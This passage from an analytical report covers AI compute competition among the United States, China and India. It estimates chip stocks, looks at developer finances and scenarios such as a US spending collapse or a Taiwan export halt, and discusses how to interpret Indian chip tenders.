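American companies would keep the chips they already own even if their spending collapsed. Based on Epoch AI's country shares and the world total implied by its July 2026 list, the United States had about 32 million H100-equivalents in mid-2026 and China had 4.4 million. If American companies bought nothing for a year while China added as much as Huawei is expected to make in 2026, the United States would still have about six times as much computing power as China, down from about seven. To catch up quickly, China would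 need imported chips or much more output from its other chipmakers.

American developers would fare differently from one another. Anthropic's annualised revenue exceeds its spending on compute, although it has other costs. OpenAI planned to spend more on compute in 2026 than its annualised revenue, so it depends more on investors. Both would probably delay their next large clusters.

Chinese competition could cause such a fall. Oxford Economics' *The moat illusion* finds that the American advantage is shrinking quickly in models but holding up reasonably well in compute, and warns that cheap Chinese models could lower the value of the hyperscalers. Trouble in the Gulf could also cause a fall, although Epoch AI judged in April 2026 that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could disrupt Gulf investment in AI but probably wouldn't derail the build-out.

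Indian developers might gain from a collapse, because Nvidia would have unsold chips and rental prices would fall. But they might also lose some of the data centres that Google, Microsoft and Amazon have promised. Cheaper chips would do little for Chinese developers unless the US government licensed more of them for export to China. American chipmakers would have a strong reason to demand those licences.

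### If Taiwan stopped shipping chips

Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to chip supply shocks as the United States. It traced chips through input-output tables, which record how much each industry buys from every other, and modelled the effects of a Taiwan shock and of decoupling. This method captures indirect effects, such as those on a carmaker that may never buy a chip itself but has to stop production if its supplier of control units can't get one. China is probably more exposed because it assembles so much of the world's electronics.

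This figure describes whole economies, and AI may be an exception. If Taiwan stopped exporting, American developers could lose a larger share of their new chips than Chinese developers would, because Huawei relies on SMIC instead of TSMC. American developers would still have far more chips already installed.

A low average share can also obscure dependence on a small input that has no substitute. China supplies just over 5 percent of the equipment and materials that American chipmakers buy, but it has about 90 percent of the rare earths needed to make chips, according to *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China* (Ruberry, 2026). Neither country could expect to benefit overall from a war between them over Taiwan, which Bloomberg Economics estimates would cost the world about $10.6 trillion in its first year, or 9.6 percent of global output (Insurance Journal, 2026).

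### The limits of three cases

Three countries are too few to test four explanations statistically, and the factors affect one another. American companies design the best chips partly because they have long had rich investors and customers. The US government can restrict China's chip purchases because of those companies' place in the supply chain, and China spends heavily on chip factories partly because of these restrictions. A change in any of these factors would eventually change the others, so the scenarios above are more reliable for a year or two than for a decade.

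The effect of state capacity is especially hard to isolate. Juhász and colleagues treat state capacity as something that can grow as a government practises industrial policy, so an agency that performs badly at first may just be new. They also show why a correlation between subsidies and results can mislead. Money goes to poorly performing companies both when a government supports struggling industries for good reasons and when it rewards its friends, so the figures may look the same. India's idle chips could likewise be the result of a badly designed programme or of a sensible one that started before there was enough demand.

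The next Indian tender could help show which of these explanations is right, because it would give providers a guaranteed customer while leaving American export rules and India's private investors much as they are. If providers install the chips on time and developers use them, the main problem was probably the design of the earlier tenders. If providers install the chips but developers don't use them, weak demand is the better explanation.
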